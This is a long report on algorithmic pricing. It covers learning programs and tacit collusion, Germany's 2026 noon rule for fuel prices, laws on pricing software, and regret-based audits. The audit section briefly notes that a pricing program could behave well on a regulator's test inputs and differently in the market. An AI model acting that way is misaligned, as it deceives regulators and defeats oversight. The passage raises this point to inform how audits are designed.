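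Suppose both programs charge 3. If one cuts its price to 2.50, its profit rises from 4.50 to 8.75 when demand is weak and from 10.50 to 18.75 when demand is strong. The gain is almost twice as large when demand is strong, but the expected loss from the price war that follows is the same, because today's demand does not affect tomorrow's. The economists Rotemberg and Saloner argued in 1986 that sellers may therefore have to charge less when demand is strong to keep one another from undercutting.

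With a discount factor of 0.96, the programs generally did not act on this incentive. Most often, in 49% of sessions, both charged the same price whether demand was weak or strong. That price averaged 2.66 and earned them 81% of the highest possible joint profit. When the researcher forced one program to make the smallest possible price cut, the cut raised that program's profit in 17% of cases if demand was weak and 31% if it was strong. Most cuts reduced profit because low prices followed for several rounds.

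The programs keep the price constant largely because they store last round's prices but not last round's demand, so they cannot distinguish a normal price for weak demand from a price cut. When the researcher let them store past demand too, 57% of sessions ended with prices that were higher in strong demand, so a constant price is poor evidence that a program ignores demand.

With a discount factor of 0.76, the programs behaved more as Rotemberg and Saloner expected. In 49% of sessions, they charged less when demand was strong (1.05 on average) than when it was weak (2.11). A regulator who saw prices fall during a boom might mistake this for healthy competition.

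The next table shows how much each seller earned per round, in the most common type of outcome, depending on who could see demand.

| Discount factor | Both see demand | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 6.92 | 6.63 | 7.02 |
| 0.76 | 3.38 | 1.92 | 3.63 |

Giving both sellers the information makes little difference. The 1.4% gap in the first row is too small to mean much, since the comparison leaves out the less common outcomes. Giving the information to only one seller has a larger effect, especially when the programs are less patient. The uninformed program treats its rival's adjustments to demand as price cuts and retaliates, which drives prices down. Unequal information had the opposite effect in Melbourne, where margins rose after Coles lost its live view of rivals' prices, although the information Coles lost was about rivals rather than demand.

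### Learning from prices the program did not charge

Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the price it has just charged. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares this with programs that also update their estimates for other prices. In its simulations, two sellers each have a unit cost of 2, and buyers will pay up to 10 and choose the cheaper seller. The competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13. The programs store no past prices and count only current profit, so they cannot punish a price cut, and the prospect of punishment does not affect the prices they choose. The table gives the final prices in 100 runs of each version.

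| What the program updates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Every price, using the rival's price and full knowledge of demand | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Other prices, knowing only that a lower price never reduces sales | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

The 10-to-20 market shows why the second version competes. Suppose both programs charge 20 and earn 500, and one estimates that charging 19 would earn 300, because its rival was cheaper when it last tried that price. An ordinary program doesn't update that estimate while it charges 20. A program that can calculate that 19 would have earned 900 moves its estimate 15% of the remaining distance toward 900 each round, to 390, then 467, then 532. After three rounds the estimate exceeds 500, so the program cuts its price without having experimented.

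The third version needs no information about rivals. A program that sold 50 units at 20 can infer that it would have sold at least 50 at 19, and so would have earned at least 450. Because this is less than the 500 it earned at 20, the inference would not move a program away from a shared price of 20, but it can stop programs from reaching that price in the first place. The programs in this study start with estimates that are too high for every price, and one that sells nothing at 15 can immediately lower its estimates for 16 to 20 as well. The result may therefore depend on those high starting estimates.

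Asker, Fershtman and Pakes prove in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023) that programs that count only current profit can settle only on competitive prices if they correctly update their profit estimate for every price. If they update only the estimate for the price they charged, they can settle on any price, though they are less likely to settle above the competitive level when there are more sellers. The share of runs that ended above that level was 100% with two sellers, 72% with three, 20% with four and 0.1% with ten.

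Random experiments were a poor substitute for information about what other prices would have earned. Even when programs still experimented in 40% of rounds after 10,000 rounds, the median final price with two sellers was 4.15, about twice the competitive level. The proof also does not cover programs that take past prices and future profit into account. When Asker and colleagues gave such programs correct information about current profits, prices fell but stayed above the competitive level. With that information, a program can calculate what a price cut would have earned in the current round, but not how its rival would have responded later.

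Researchers disagree about what the high prices in the first version show. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, attribute them to the programs' mechanical exploration. They argue that with random exploration, programs that update only their estimate for the price they charged learn genuine collusion. Both explanations may be right for different programs, and correcting the estimates would lower prices less where the programs have learned to punish.

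### Mistakes that line up

Programs that never see each other's prices can also return repeatedly to high prices while they keep experimenting. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, trace this to a link between the programs' mistakes. In their pricing example, two sellers with no costs can each charge 0.50 or 2. Each earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.50. If only one charges 0.50, it earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing. A seller therefore earns more at the low price, whatever its rival charges.

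Suppose both programs charge 2. Each occasionally tries 0.50 and earns 1.25, so its estimate of what the low price earns gradually rises. When one program switches to the low price, the other stops selling and soon switches too. Both now earn 0.625, and their estimates for the low price fall quickly because they use it every round. But they rarely try the high price, so their estimates for it stay close to what it earned when both were charging it. Soon the estimates for the high price are higher again, and both programs return to it.

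The programs experiment independently, but each one's profit depends on the other's price, so their errors move together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. If the programs also updated their estimates for the price they were not charging, each would learn that charging 2 against a rival at 0.50 earns nothing, and the cycle would end. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if one choice is best whatever the rival does, programs that update all their estimates at the same speed learn to make it. In the market Asker and colleagues study, such programs end up charging 2.03 or 2.13.

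More experiments would also break the link, but it could take a great many. Banchio and Mantegazza calculate how many for a game in which two players each put 2 dollars into a shared pool or keep them. The pool grows by a factor *g*, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money always pays more, just as the low price does. For programs that start with identical estimates and learn in very small steps, lasting cooperation is possible only if the share of rounds in which they choose at random is below

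$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

If *g* is 1.8, the limit is 67%. Researchers typically set at most 10% of prices at random, and a firm is unlikely to want to set two-thirds of its prices that way.

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies a similar game with bandit programs that have no information that a rival exists. Two identical programs always learn to charge the high price if they choose without randomness. They sometimes do if their random experiments fade out, and never do in the long run if they keep experimenting at a steady rate. The last result seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose programs kept cooperating while they experimented in 10% of rounds. The results probably differ because Douglas and colleagues' programs average all the profits a price has ever earned, while Banchio and Mantegazza's programs give more weight to recent profits,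 which keeps their estimates from settling.

Seeing the rival's prices can leave such mistakes uncorrected and can create new ones. In Cho and Williams (2024), *Collusive Outcomes without Collusion*, two sellers that care only about current profit each use observed prices to estimate how the other responds to their own price. Both prices vary slightly at random. If they happen to rise and fall together for a while, each seller infers that its rival follows its lead, and so raises its own price. Because both do this, each sees the other's price rise too, which seems to confirm the inference.

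The effect can be large, because a seller that expects its rival to match every price change will charge the monopoly price. In Cho and Williams's model, the random variation eventually pulls prices back down, and later the cycle starts again. Prices don't go through these cycles when sellers assume their rival will not react.

### Knowing the rival's program

A rival's past prices don't show how it would respond to a price cut. Suppose a rival in the 10-to-20 market has charged 20 in every round. If its program always charges 20, a seller can keep undercutting it. If the program drops to 11 forever after any cut, the seller gains only once. The price history is the same in both cases, but a seller that could read the program would know which it faced. It would cut its price in the first case and, if it was patient enough, leave its price unchanged in the second.

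Learning programs pick up some of this knowledge by trial and error, so their profits drop when they meet a new rival. In simulations by Calzolari and colleagues, Δ fell from 75% to about 40%, then recovered to above 60% within a few thousand rounds.

Theory suggests that firms would use direct knowledge of each other's programs to keep prices high. Lamba and Zhuk prove that when firms choose their algorithms in response to their rival's, prices end up at or near the monopoly level. According to Asker and colleagues, Salcedo argued in 2015 that changes in demand can let firms infer a rival's algorithm and adapt their own to support higher prices. The firms in these models plan ahead, so the results may not hold for programs that only learn from profits. The results are still a reason to be careful about making firms publish their pricing code, since a program written to retaliate deters price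 cuts better if rivals can read it.

### What publication does to both sides

A transparency mandate can make learning sellers compete more or less, depending on the programs they use. Programs that remember rivals' prices and count future profit can use published prices to punish price cuts. Programs that count only current profit can use them to correct their estimates, which leads them to compete. In the simulations, better estimates lowered the median price from 8.34 to 2.13. Showing programs their rival's past output raised Δ from 76% to 80% in one case and from 72% to 84% in another. These figures come from different markets and different programs, so they don't show which effect would be larger. To predict a mandate's effect, a regulator would have to know what kind of programs the sellers use.

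Regulators could try to help pricing programs estimate profits without showing them rivals' prices. Banchio and Mantegazza propose that whoever runs a market tell each participant only what it would have earned from its other choices. Google's display advertising auctions already do something similar by telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. The proposal is for mechanisms in which honest bidding is always the best choice. It would work less well for shops, because the feedback can reveal a rival's price. In the 10-to-20 market, a seller told that it would have won every customer at 17 but only half at 18 would know that its rival had charged 18.

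Publishing prices with a delay might better separate their use in estimation from their use in punishment. A program can improve its estimates with last week's prices if the market has not changed much, but punishment deters less when it comes late. None of these simulations tests delayed publication, though. Delayed prices would also be of little use to buyers, who need current ones, and sellers can read any prices that buyers can.

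Hiding prices does not guarantee competition either. The programs that reached a median price of 8.34 had no access to rivals' prices, and neither did the programs studied by Banchio and Mantegazza or by Douglas and colleagues. When prices are hidden, sellers can still have stale estimates and make linked mistakes, and they lack the information that could correct them.

None of these studies models how buyers search for prices, so none simulates the full effect of a mandate. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Asker and colleagues' study and Banchio and Mantegazza's pricing examples, every buyer goes to the cheapest seller, as if buyers already knew every price. Calzolari and colleagues model a single market price, so buyers have nothing to compare. In these models, publishing prices therefore cannot bring extra customers to a seller that cuts its price.

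In a real market, publishing prices might make more buyers notice a cut. A program that tried one would then record a higher profit and be more likely to cut again. The simulations may therefore understate how much publication helps where buyers are poorly informed. Programs that calculate the profit from unused prices also need an estimate of how many buyers would switch. In the 10-to-20 market, a program using the assumption that nobody would notice a cut from 20 to 19 would calculate a profit of 450 from the cut and stay at 20, even if it had data on its rival's price.

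## Limits on when prices may rise

Petrol stations in Germany and Austria may cut their prices at any time but raise them only at noon. Both governments wanted to make prices easier for drivers to follow. The German bill left cuts unlimited to preserve price competition. But a station has less reason to cut its price if it can't raise it again until the next noon.

### What an early cut costs

Suppose the two sellers in the 10-to-20 market set prices every hour, and both charge 20 at noon. One later cuts to 19 and earns 900 that hour instead of 500, and the other matches the cut in the next hour. If both could return to 20 an hour after that, the first seller would gain 350 overall. But if prices may rise only at noon, both have to stay at 19 or below until the next noon, and the first seller earns at least 50 less in each remaining hour. A cut at 1 pm then loses at least 700, a cut at 3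 am breaks even at best, and a cut at 11 am gains the full 400. Sellers therefore have a reason to keep prices high in the afternoon and compete in the last hours before noon.

Denter (2026) shows in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* that a station with no competitor may also start high. Suppose fuel costs the station nothing, and at price *p* it sells 10 − *p* units in a slow period and 16 − *p* in a busy one. The afternoon is slow, and the next morning is equally likely to be slow or busy. If the station can set prices freely, it charges 5 in the afternoon, then 5 if the morning is slow or 8 if it is busy. If it can't raise its price overnight, it charges 6 in the afternoon, then 5 if the morning is slow or 6 if it is busy. The expected average price is 5.75 either way, but buyers gain overall from the restriction because it lowers the price in the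 busy period, when they buy more.

In Denter's model, the rule raises the average price only if busy periods are much busier than slow ones. If busy sales are 40 − *p*, the station posts 20 from the start, although nobody will pay more than 10 in the slow afternoon. (The difference in demand doesn't have to be as large as Denter's formula implies. With busy sales of 30 − *p*, the station starts at 8.33 under the formula, for an expected profit of 116.7, but it would earn 125 by starting at 15.) In every such case the station sells nothing for a whole period, which is hard to imagine at a real petrol station, so the model explains high starting prices better than it explains a higher average.

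*Austrian-Style Gasoline Price Regulation* (Obradovits, 2012) adds a competitor, so that two stations sell in each of two periods. In each period some drivers compare both prices, and the rest pick a station at random. Under the rule, a low price in the first period limits what a station can charge in the second, so the stations compete less for the drivers who compare prices in the first period and more in the second. Obradovits proves that these effects cancel exactly. Suppose costs and buyers are as in the 10-to-20 market, with 100 drivers in each period, half of whom compare prices. Each station then earns 500 over the day and drivers pay 15 on average, with or without the rule.

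Drivers who can easily wait for the second period gain from the rule, and those who can't wait lose. Drivers as a group lose, because waiting is inconvenient. If 10 of them each accept an inconvenience worth 0.20 to buy later, total spending stays the same and drivers are worse off by 2 in total. The model covers a single day, so it cannot show whether the rule makes tacit collusion easier.

### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

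A noon rule puts every station on the same timetable for price rises. In most markets, the timetable depends on each seller's software. Brown and MacKay told Britain's competition regulator that, of the five large American online retailers in their *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), some changed prices weekly, some daily and some within an hour. The retailers that changed prices more often charged substantially less.

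In Brown and MacKay's model, as in Melbourne after Coles lost its live data, a difference in pricing speed can raise every seller's price. The slow seller gains little from a low price because a fast rival will soon undercut it. Prices can therefore rise without either seller threatening a price war, even though the undercutting looks like healthy competition.

Brown and MacKay (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* that a fast seller can go further by committing its software to a threat. Suppose its program in the 10-to-20 market charges 20 whenever the slow seller does, and otherwise immediately undercuts the slow seller by 1. The slow seller earns 500 by charging 20 and nothing at any lower price. Charging 20 is therefore its best choice even if it counts only current profit, so a simple learning program could learn to do the same.

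The noon rule removes speed differences for price rises but not for cuts. A station with fast software can still undercut a slow one within minutes. Carrying out a threat to undercut costs it more, though, because it can't raise its price again until noon.

### Germany's noon rule

Fuel prices rose sharply after the Iran war began on 28 February 2026. German stations were then changing their prices up to 22 times a day on average, according to the government's guide, Bundesregierung's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*. The noon rule took effect on 1 April. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026) also binds companies that dictate prices to station operators. It sets fines of up to €100,000 and requires the economics ministry to report on the law after a year.

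Two weeks before the rule began, Siemroth (2026), in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, estimated what such a rule could achieve. On weekdays in February, petrol was most expensive at 7 am and cheapest at 7 pm, with a gap of almost 10 cents a litre. Siemroth inferred from this pattern how many drivers were sensitive to price at each hour, and calculated the prices that would follow from each possible reset time. The best reset time was 11 am, which would lead stations to keep their prices constant all day. They would no longer drop prices in the evening, because they could not raise them again in time for the morning commuters. Even then, drivers would save only 0.2 cents a litre on average, or 10 cents on a 50-litre tank, and those who used to buy in the evening would pay more.

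Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins*, found that under the noon rule prices peaked once a day instead of seven or eight times. Prices jumped at noon, stayed high until about 4 pm and were lowest between 7 am and noon. This roughly fits Obradovits's model, in which stations start with high prices and compete later.

Jung and colleagues at the research institutes ZEW and DICE also measured margins at about 15,000 stations, using a three-day average of wholesale prices. Petrol margins rose by 5.7 to 6.4 cents a litre between the two weeks before 1 April and the two weeks after, depending on the controls. With value-added tax of 19%, a 6-cent increase in the margin adds about 7 cents to the pump price.

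The estimates for diesel were 2.3 to 3.1 cents and not statistically significant, which is only weak evidence that diesel margins stayed the same. With the most controls, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.6 cents to a rise of 7.3 cents, which includes the whole of the petrol estimate.

Margins may have risen even in the morning, although Jung and colleagues describe their hourly results as showing lower margins then. Those results are relative to the change at midnight. Margins changed by about 5 cents less than that at 7 am and 4 cents more at noon. If the midnight margin rose by roughly the daily average of 6 cents, the 7 am margin rose by about 1 cent. Denter's simpler comparison of the same weeks also found higher average petrol prices at every hour, although crude oil was about 1 cent cheaper.

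Margins rose most at independent stations and small chains, by 6.5 to 7 cents for petrol. The increase was about 0.3 cents smaller at medium-sized chains and 0.8 cents smaller at chains with at least 400 stations. ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation* suggests that large companies raised margins less because they are more likely to attract the attention of competition authorities. This is plausible, since the same package of laws gave the competition authority more power over fuel companies. All the chains faced the same war and holidays, so outside events are less likely to distort the comparison between them than the main estimate. But the comparison explains only a small part of the increase.

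### Was it the rule or the war?

The rule took effect across Germany on the same day, so the study has no unaffected stations for comparison. It assumes that margins would have continued along their earlier path without the rule, but that path is hard to judge from two weeks in the middle of an oil crisis.

Slow adjustment to the war could produce the same result. The researchers say petrol prices responded to the war more slowly than diesel prices. If stations were still catching up with higher wholesale costs in March, their margins would have been unusually low just before the rule and would have recovered in April even without it. A three-day average of wholesale prices corrects for only a short delay.

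The timing of the increase makes a gradual recovery less likely to be the whole explanation. Petrol margins moved within about 2 cents in either direction during the two weeks before the rule, then jumped as soon as it started. Easter fell in the first week, when the estimated effect peaked at about 8 cents, and the researchers had to estimate wholesale prices for the public holidays. But the effect was still just under 6 cents after Easter. A short-term increase in margins therefore seems likely, though its size is less certain than the narrow spread of estimates suggests.

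The study also has no data on how much fuel drivers bought at each hour. If many of them switched from buying in the afternoon to buying in the late morning, they paid less than the average posted price. Drivers who had to fill up on a long journey in the early afternoon could not save this way.

### From summer to late 2026

A longer comparison would not easily settle the question, because the governing coalition agreed on 12 April to cut fuel tax by about 17 cents a litre for two months. The government's first evaluation came in June. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports that stations were then changing prices six or seven times a day, and that prices had become steadier but apparently not lower.

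Prices changed less often under the rule, but the changes were not smaller. Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) quotes an expert from the motoring club ADAC, who put the gap between the day's highest and lowest diesel prices at 17 cents a litre in September, more than before the rule. Consumer advocates complained that prices are lowest in the late morning, when most people are at work. Justus Haucap, who co-wrote the margin study, said some stations changed their opening hours because they could no longer earn as much at night.

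Stations have broken the rule thousands of times. Some breaches were technical faults or increases a few minutes after noon, but the competition authority also found serious ones in the first weeks. The authority can easily detect them because stations must report each price change within five minutes. The federal states are responsible for punishing breaches, and some don't want the rule. Schleswig-Holstein asked the Bundesrat in September to support abolishing it. In November, Rhineland-Palatinate assigned enforcement to one of its authorities while calling for the rule's abolition, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Preiswirrwarr an Tankstellen* (2026). The rule was still in force then, and the ministry's full report is not due until after April 2027.

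About two-thirds of the independent stations that answered an industry survey also favoured abolishing the rule, according to dpa-AFX's *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026). This is odd if the rule still earns them an extra 6 or 7 cents a litre. The early gain may have faded, or lost sales in the afternoon and at night may outweigh it, but the published evidence doesn't show which.

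### Austria and Perth

Austria and the Australian city of Perth have much longer experience with limits on price changes, but their rules differ from Germany's.

| | Germany, from 2026 | Austria, from 2011 | Perth, from 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When prices may rise | Noon | Noon | 6 am |
| When prices may fall | Any time | Any time | 6 am |
| Prices in the public database | All stations | Only the cheaper half | All stations, including tomorrow's prices |

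Austria's results look better than those from Germany's first months. Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert (2021) compared Austrian fuel prices with a statistical benchmark built from markets without the rule. Denter and Siemroth each report that the study found the rule lowered prices, especially for petrol, but Jung and colleagues cite it as showing no clear effect on average prices. Siemroth also reports that Dewenter and colleagues found lower prices in 2017, and that a 2025 study by Bernhardt and colleagues suggests greater transparency may have partly offset the initial fall over time.

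In a laboratory experiment, however, Haucap and Müller (2012) found that Austria's noon rule tended to raise prices and profits. Obradovits attributes this to easier coordination between the players, and notes that an early Austrian study found lower prices but used weekly data, which cannot show how prices move within a day. Austria's price site also gives cheap stations an advantage that Germany's database doesn't. The experiment may have lacked this advantage, and the noon rule may work better alongside such a site.

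Sellers may adapt slowly to a rule, as Perth's Fuelwatch programme shows. Stations submit the next day's prices by 2 pm and must charge them for 24 hours from 6 am. No station can react to another within the day, so differences in reaction speed don't matter. Obradovits cites a study by Wang (2009), in which average prices tended to fall after the rule began but returned to their old level within months.

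The larger change came years later. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, studied every station's daily prices from 2001 to 2015. Prices moved in cycles like Melbourne's, with jumps of about 11 Australian cents a litre. Until 2009 the jumps could fall on any day of the week, and cycles lasted one to five weeks. Then BP, the largest retailer, began to lead increases on Thursdays and tested whether rivals would follow. The other retailers increasingly did after a price war between BP and Caltex around the turn of 2010. The daily cuts also settled at 2 cents from March 2010, and the pattern was stable by August 2012.

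A Perth retailer that raises its price alone must keep the higher price for 24 hours. If all retailers expect a jump on Thursday, none has to raise its price before the others. Average margins rose from 4.9 to 10 cents after March 2010, but margins were growing in other Australian cities too. Relative to those cities, Perth's margins rose by 1 to 3.5 cents, or 19% to 64%, depending on the period used.

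Fuelwatch had been running for eight years before the Thursday jumps appeared, so the rule alone does not explain them, but it did let every retailer see exactly what the others charged and when. Germany's rule gives stations a time at which everyone expects prices to rise, which BP took three years to establish. Aral and Shell stations had already settled on noon by themselves in 2015. The law doesn't set the size of the increases, and stations may take years to coordinate on that. If they adapt as slowly as Perth's did, the ministry's report will come too early to detect that coordination.

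### Pricing programs under a noon rule

None of these cases isolates the effect of pricing software. Assad and colleagues inferred that many German stations had adopted it by 2019, so programs were probably setting prices both before and after the noon rule. Jung and colleagues compare chains by size, but size is a poor proxy for software use. The Perth data record the brand behind each price but not whether a person or a program chose it. Brown and MacKay study automated pricing, but in a market without limits on price rises.

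How learning programs would respond can therefore only be inferred. To learn that a cut costs more at 1 pm than at 11 am, a program would need to have the time of day as an input and to count future profit. A program that counts only the current round would record a profit of 900 from a cut to 19 at either time, and would go on cutting early. Under a noon rule, simple programs might therefore keep competing in the afternoon, while programs that give more weight to future profit learn to wait.

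A rule that lets prices rise only at noon makes it much more expensive to experiment with lower prices. Suppose a program in the 10-to-20 market changes its price every ten minutes, and its rival stays at 20. Trying a price of 12 for one round normally costs the program 300. Under the noon rule, a program that tries 12 at 1 pm can't raise its price again until the next noon, so the trial lasts 138 rounds and costs 41,400. A firm would probably allow such trials only shortly before noon, and the program would then learn little about afternoon drivers. In Wu and Zeevi's model, steady random variation in prices brings them down to the competitive level, so a rule that discourages this variation could help keep prices high.

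Because stations now raise prices together at noon, programs that ignore rivals' prices could also misjudge demand, as in Baek and colleagues' model. But German stations already raised prices at similar times before April, up to eight times a day, so the noon rule may not have made this mistake much worse.

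## Choosing and testing rules for markets of learning sellers

Competition authorities can act against firms that agree on prices, but they have much less power over promises that firms make independently, or over programs that separately learn to charge high prices. A regulator that wants to prevent such prices may need new rules. Since well-meant rules can raise prices, the regulator also needs a way to test them.

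### What the law covers

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes how courts came to exclude tacit collusion from this prohibition. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, explained that a court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore how competitors will react to its prices. In 1993 the Supreme Court called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful." Similar prices therefore count as evidence of an agreement only when something else also points to one.

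Most-favored-customer and price-parity clauses are agreements between a seller and a buyer or platform, so courts can strike them down, but usually only after weighing the harm against the benefits. If competitors have not agreed with each other to adopt the clauses, a court may also want evidence of harmful intent, as in the Ethyl case. Price-matching guarantees are harder to challenge unless courts accept Edlin's view that they too are agreements with buyers.

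In 2024, in the best-known American case about pricing software, the Department of Justice sued RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software. The department alleged that landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*). Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage could train its software on landlords' confidential data only once the data were a year old. Such terms would not affect landlords whose separate programs learned from public rents to charge more.

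California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, has a similar gap. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", which Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* says the law defines as a method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. The law bars anyone from using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *AB 325*. It also makes cases easier to bring, because complaints no longer need to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025).

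Bloomberg Law's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) reports that AB 325 covers public as well as confidential data but does not apply to businesses that use their own software. It would therefore not cover two shops with separate Q-learning programs, even if the programs punished each other's price cuts. If several shops hired the same service to check rivals' prices and pay refunds under a price guarantee, however, the service would seem to fit the law's definition of covered software, as would the free repricing tool that Amazon gives its sellers. Using either would remain lawful unless it involved an agreement or coercion.

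New York has focused on rents and personal data. In *AB 325 and SB 763*, Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith contrast California's general law with a New York law on algorithms that recommend rents. Since November 2025, New York has also required businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2025, *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect*). According to the law firm Benesch, a federal court dismissed a challenge to this requirement in October 2025. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) shows that retailers appealed.

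New York's legislature voted in June 2026 to ban such pricing altogether (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*), and New Jersey's governor signed a ban in July (ABC7 New York, 2026, *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey*).

If a ban on personalised prices also covered discounts, it could have the side effect of discouraging price cuts, as a same-time most-favored-customer clause does. Suppose both sellers in the 10-to-20 market charge 12, and one uses personal data to offer 11 to its rival's customers only. It earns 100 from its own customers and 50 from its rival's, a gain of 50. If it had to charge everyone 11, it would gain nothing. However, the difference in this market is only one price step.

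European Union and British law also focus on agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. Using software to carry out an agreement is no defence. In 2016 Britain's competition authority fined an online poster seller for agreeing with a competitor not to undercut each other on Amazon, an agreement the seller had implemented with repricing software. Both systems let a firm adapt independently to rivals' prices but are stricter than American law about wide parity clauses.

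| Law | What it restricts | Does it cover one seller's own guarantee or clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act | Agreements that restrain trade | Clauses, if the harm outweighs the benefits; guarantees are doubtful |
| California's AB 325 | Shared pricing algorithms, with an agreement or coercion | Not on its own |
| New York's disclosure law | Personalised prices without a notice | No |
| EU and UK competition law | Agreements, concerted practices and abuse by dominant firms | Wide parity clauses often; guarantees rarely |
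| EU Digital Markets Act | Conduct of the largest platforms | Their parity clauses, both wide and narrow |

### Auditing what a program did

Hartline and colleagues propose that regulators check a program's pricing record instead of looking for an agreement. They argue that source code reveals little about a neural network, and that a program could behave well on a regulator's test inputs and differently in the market, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. A seller would pass their audit if it could not have earned noticeably more by replacing each price it charged with another, given what rivals were charging. This is the stricter of the two regret standards that Maiti and colleagues compare.

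Suppose a program in the 10-to-20 market charges 20 in 90% of rounds and tries each of the other ten prices in 1%, while its rival always charges 20. Neither seller has made any promises. For every round, the program records the probability it gave each price, the price it drew and the number of units it sold.

The auditor then estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices. When the program tries 19, the seller sells 100 units, and the auditor divides this by the 1% probability of choosing 19 and records 10,000. In all other rounds the auditor records zero for 19. Over many rounds the average is about 100, which is the correct figure. The auditor can then calculate that replacing 20 with 19 would have raised profit from 500 to 900 in 90% of rounds. Adding the smaller gains from replacing the trial prices brings the seller's regret to about 405 a round.

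This calculation requires the seller's unit cost, which the auditor may not know. The auditor therefore repeats the calculation for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest regret. The auditor then adds a margin of error, which is larger if the program rarely tried other prices. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice the regulator's target.

A program that keeps the price at 20 because it expects retaliation would fail the audit, since the audit takes the rival's price in each round as given and ignores later price wars. A program that had never learned what 19 earns would also fail. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) defends failing both programs by considering only whether a seller competed, which avoids the dispute over whether high prices are collusion or a mistake.

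The weaker standard, which compares a seller's record with the best single price, would be easy to evade. In an example from 2024, one seller recognises buyers who can't afford much and charges them 0.30, while both sellers charge everyone else a collusive 0.66. No single price would have earned the first seller more, but it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. In 2025 Hartline and colleagues showed that a seller can also manipulate many programs that meet only the weaker standard into charging high prices, and that both sellers then meet that standard.

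Uncertainty about costs is a more serious problem. If the seller's unit cost is *c*, cutting from 20 to 19 changes its profit by

$$100(19-c)-50(20-c)=900-50c.$$

The gain is 400 at the true cost of 10 but disappears at a cost of 18. A regulator that accepts 18 as plausible would not object to a price of 20. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness with simulated Q-learning programs, which failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs well and passed when the range of plausible costs was too wide. The audit would therefore suit petrol, where wholesale prices are public, better than goods whose costs only the seller knows.

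The audit may also need a great deal of data. Hartline and colleagues give a formula for how many rounds are enough. Suppose the program tries each of the 11 prices at least 1% of the time, the target regret and the permitted error are both 100 a round, and the regulator wants 95% confidence. The formula then gives about 8 billion rounds, or 160,000 years at one price change every ten minutes. This is a worst-case figure, and a real audit could probably use far less data, but a regulator should see it work on real sales before making it compulsory. The trial prices would also reduce the seller's profit, by about 9 out of 100 a round in a market where both sellers charge 12.

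The 2025 version no longer requires sellers to try every price. For a price the seller never charged, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the data. A seller that has always charged 20 would fail, because it might have sold to everyone at 19. It could pass only by trying 19 and showing that the lower price did not raise its profit.

### Why price matching would pass

Under price matching, a seller could show that. As in the earlier example, two matching programs that charge 20 meet the stricter regret standard because cutting the price wins no customers. This holds whatever cost the auditor assumes, so both would pass the audit while buyers pay the monopoly price. This limit of the audit is an inference from the 10-to-20 market.

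Auditing the decision to offer the guarantee would not help. If one seller drops its promise and its rival keeps its own, the first seller still wins no customers by cutting its price to 19. Neither seller could have done better by changing its own price, promise or both, because prices fall only if the rival changes too. A retroactive most-favored-customer clause can have the same effect if the refunds cancel what a cut earns in its first round. Under a noon rule, the audit would wrongly fail a seller for not making an early cut that would have cost it money for the rest of the day.

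A regulator could instead calculate regret as if the guarantees did not exist. A cut from 20 to 19 would then have earned 900, and the regret would be 400. The seller's records don't contain the 900 figure, so the regulator would have to estimate how many of the rival's customers would have switched, using data from before the guarantees or from a region without them. It would also be unfair to punish a seller for not making a cut that its rival's promise had made unprofitable.

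This benchmark is more useful for judging the guarantees than for judging the seller. If regret is zero with the guarantees and 400 without them, the guarantees make undercutting unprofitable, and the regulator should act against them. If regret is high both with and without them, the guarantees are not the main problem, and the regulator should examine the pricing programs.

### Steering buyers to cheaper sellers

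A platform can increase the reward for undercutting by showing buyers the cheaper seller. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) tests two ways of doing this with Q-learning programs in a market much like that of Calvano and colleagues. Under simple steering, some or all buyers see only the seller with the lowest price. Dynamic steering also lets that seller keep its place in the next round unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin.

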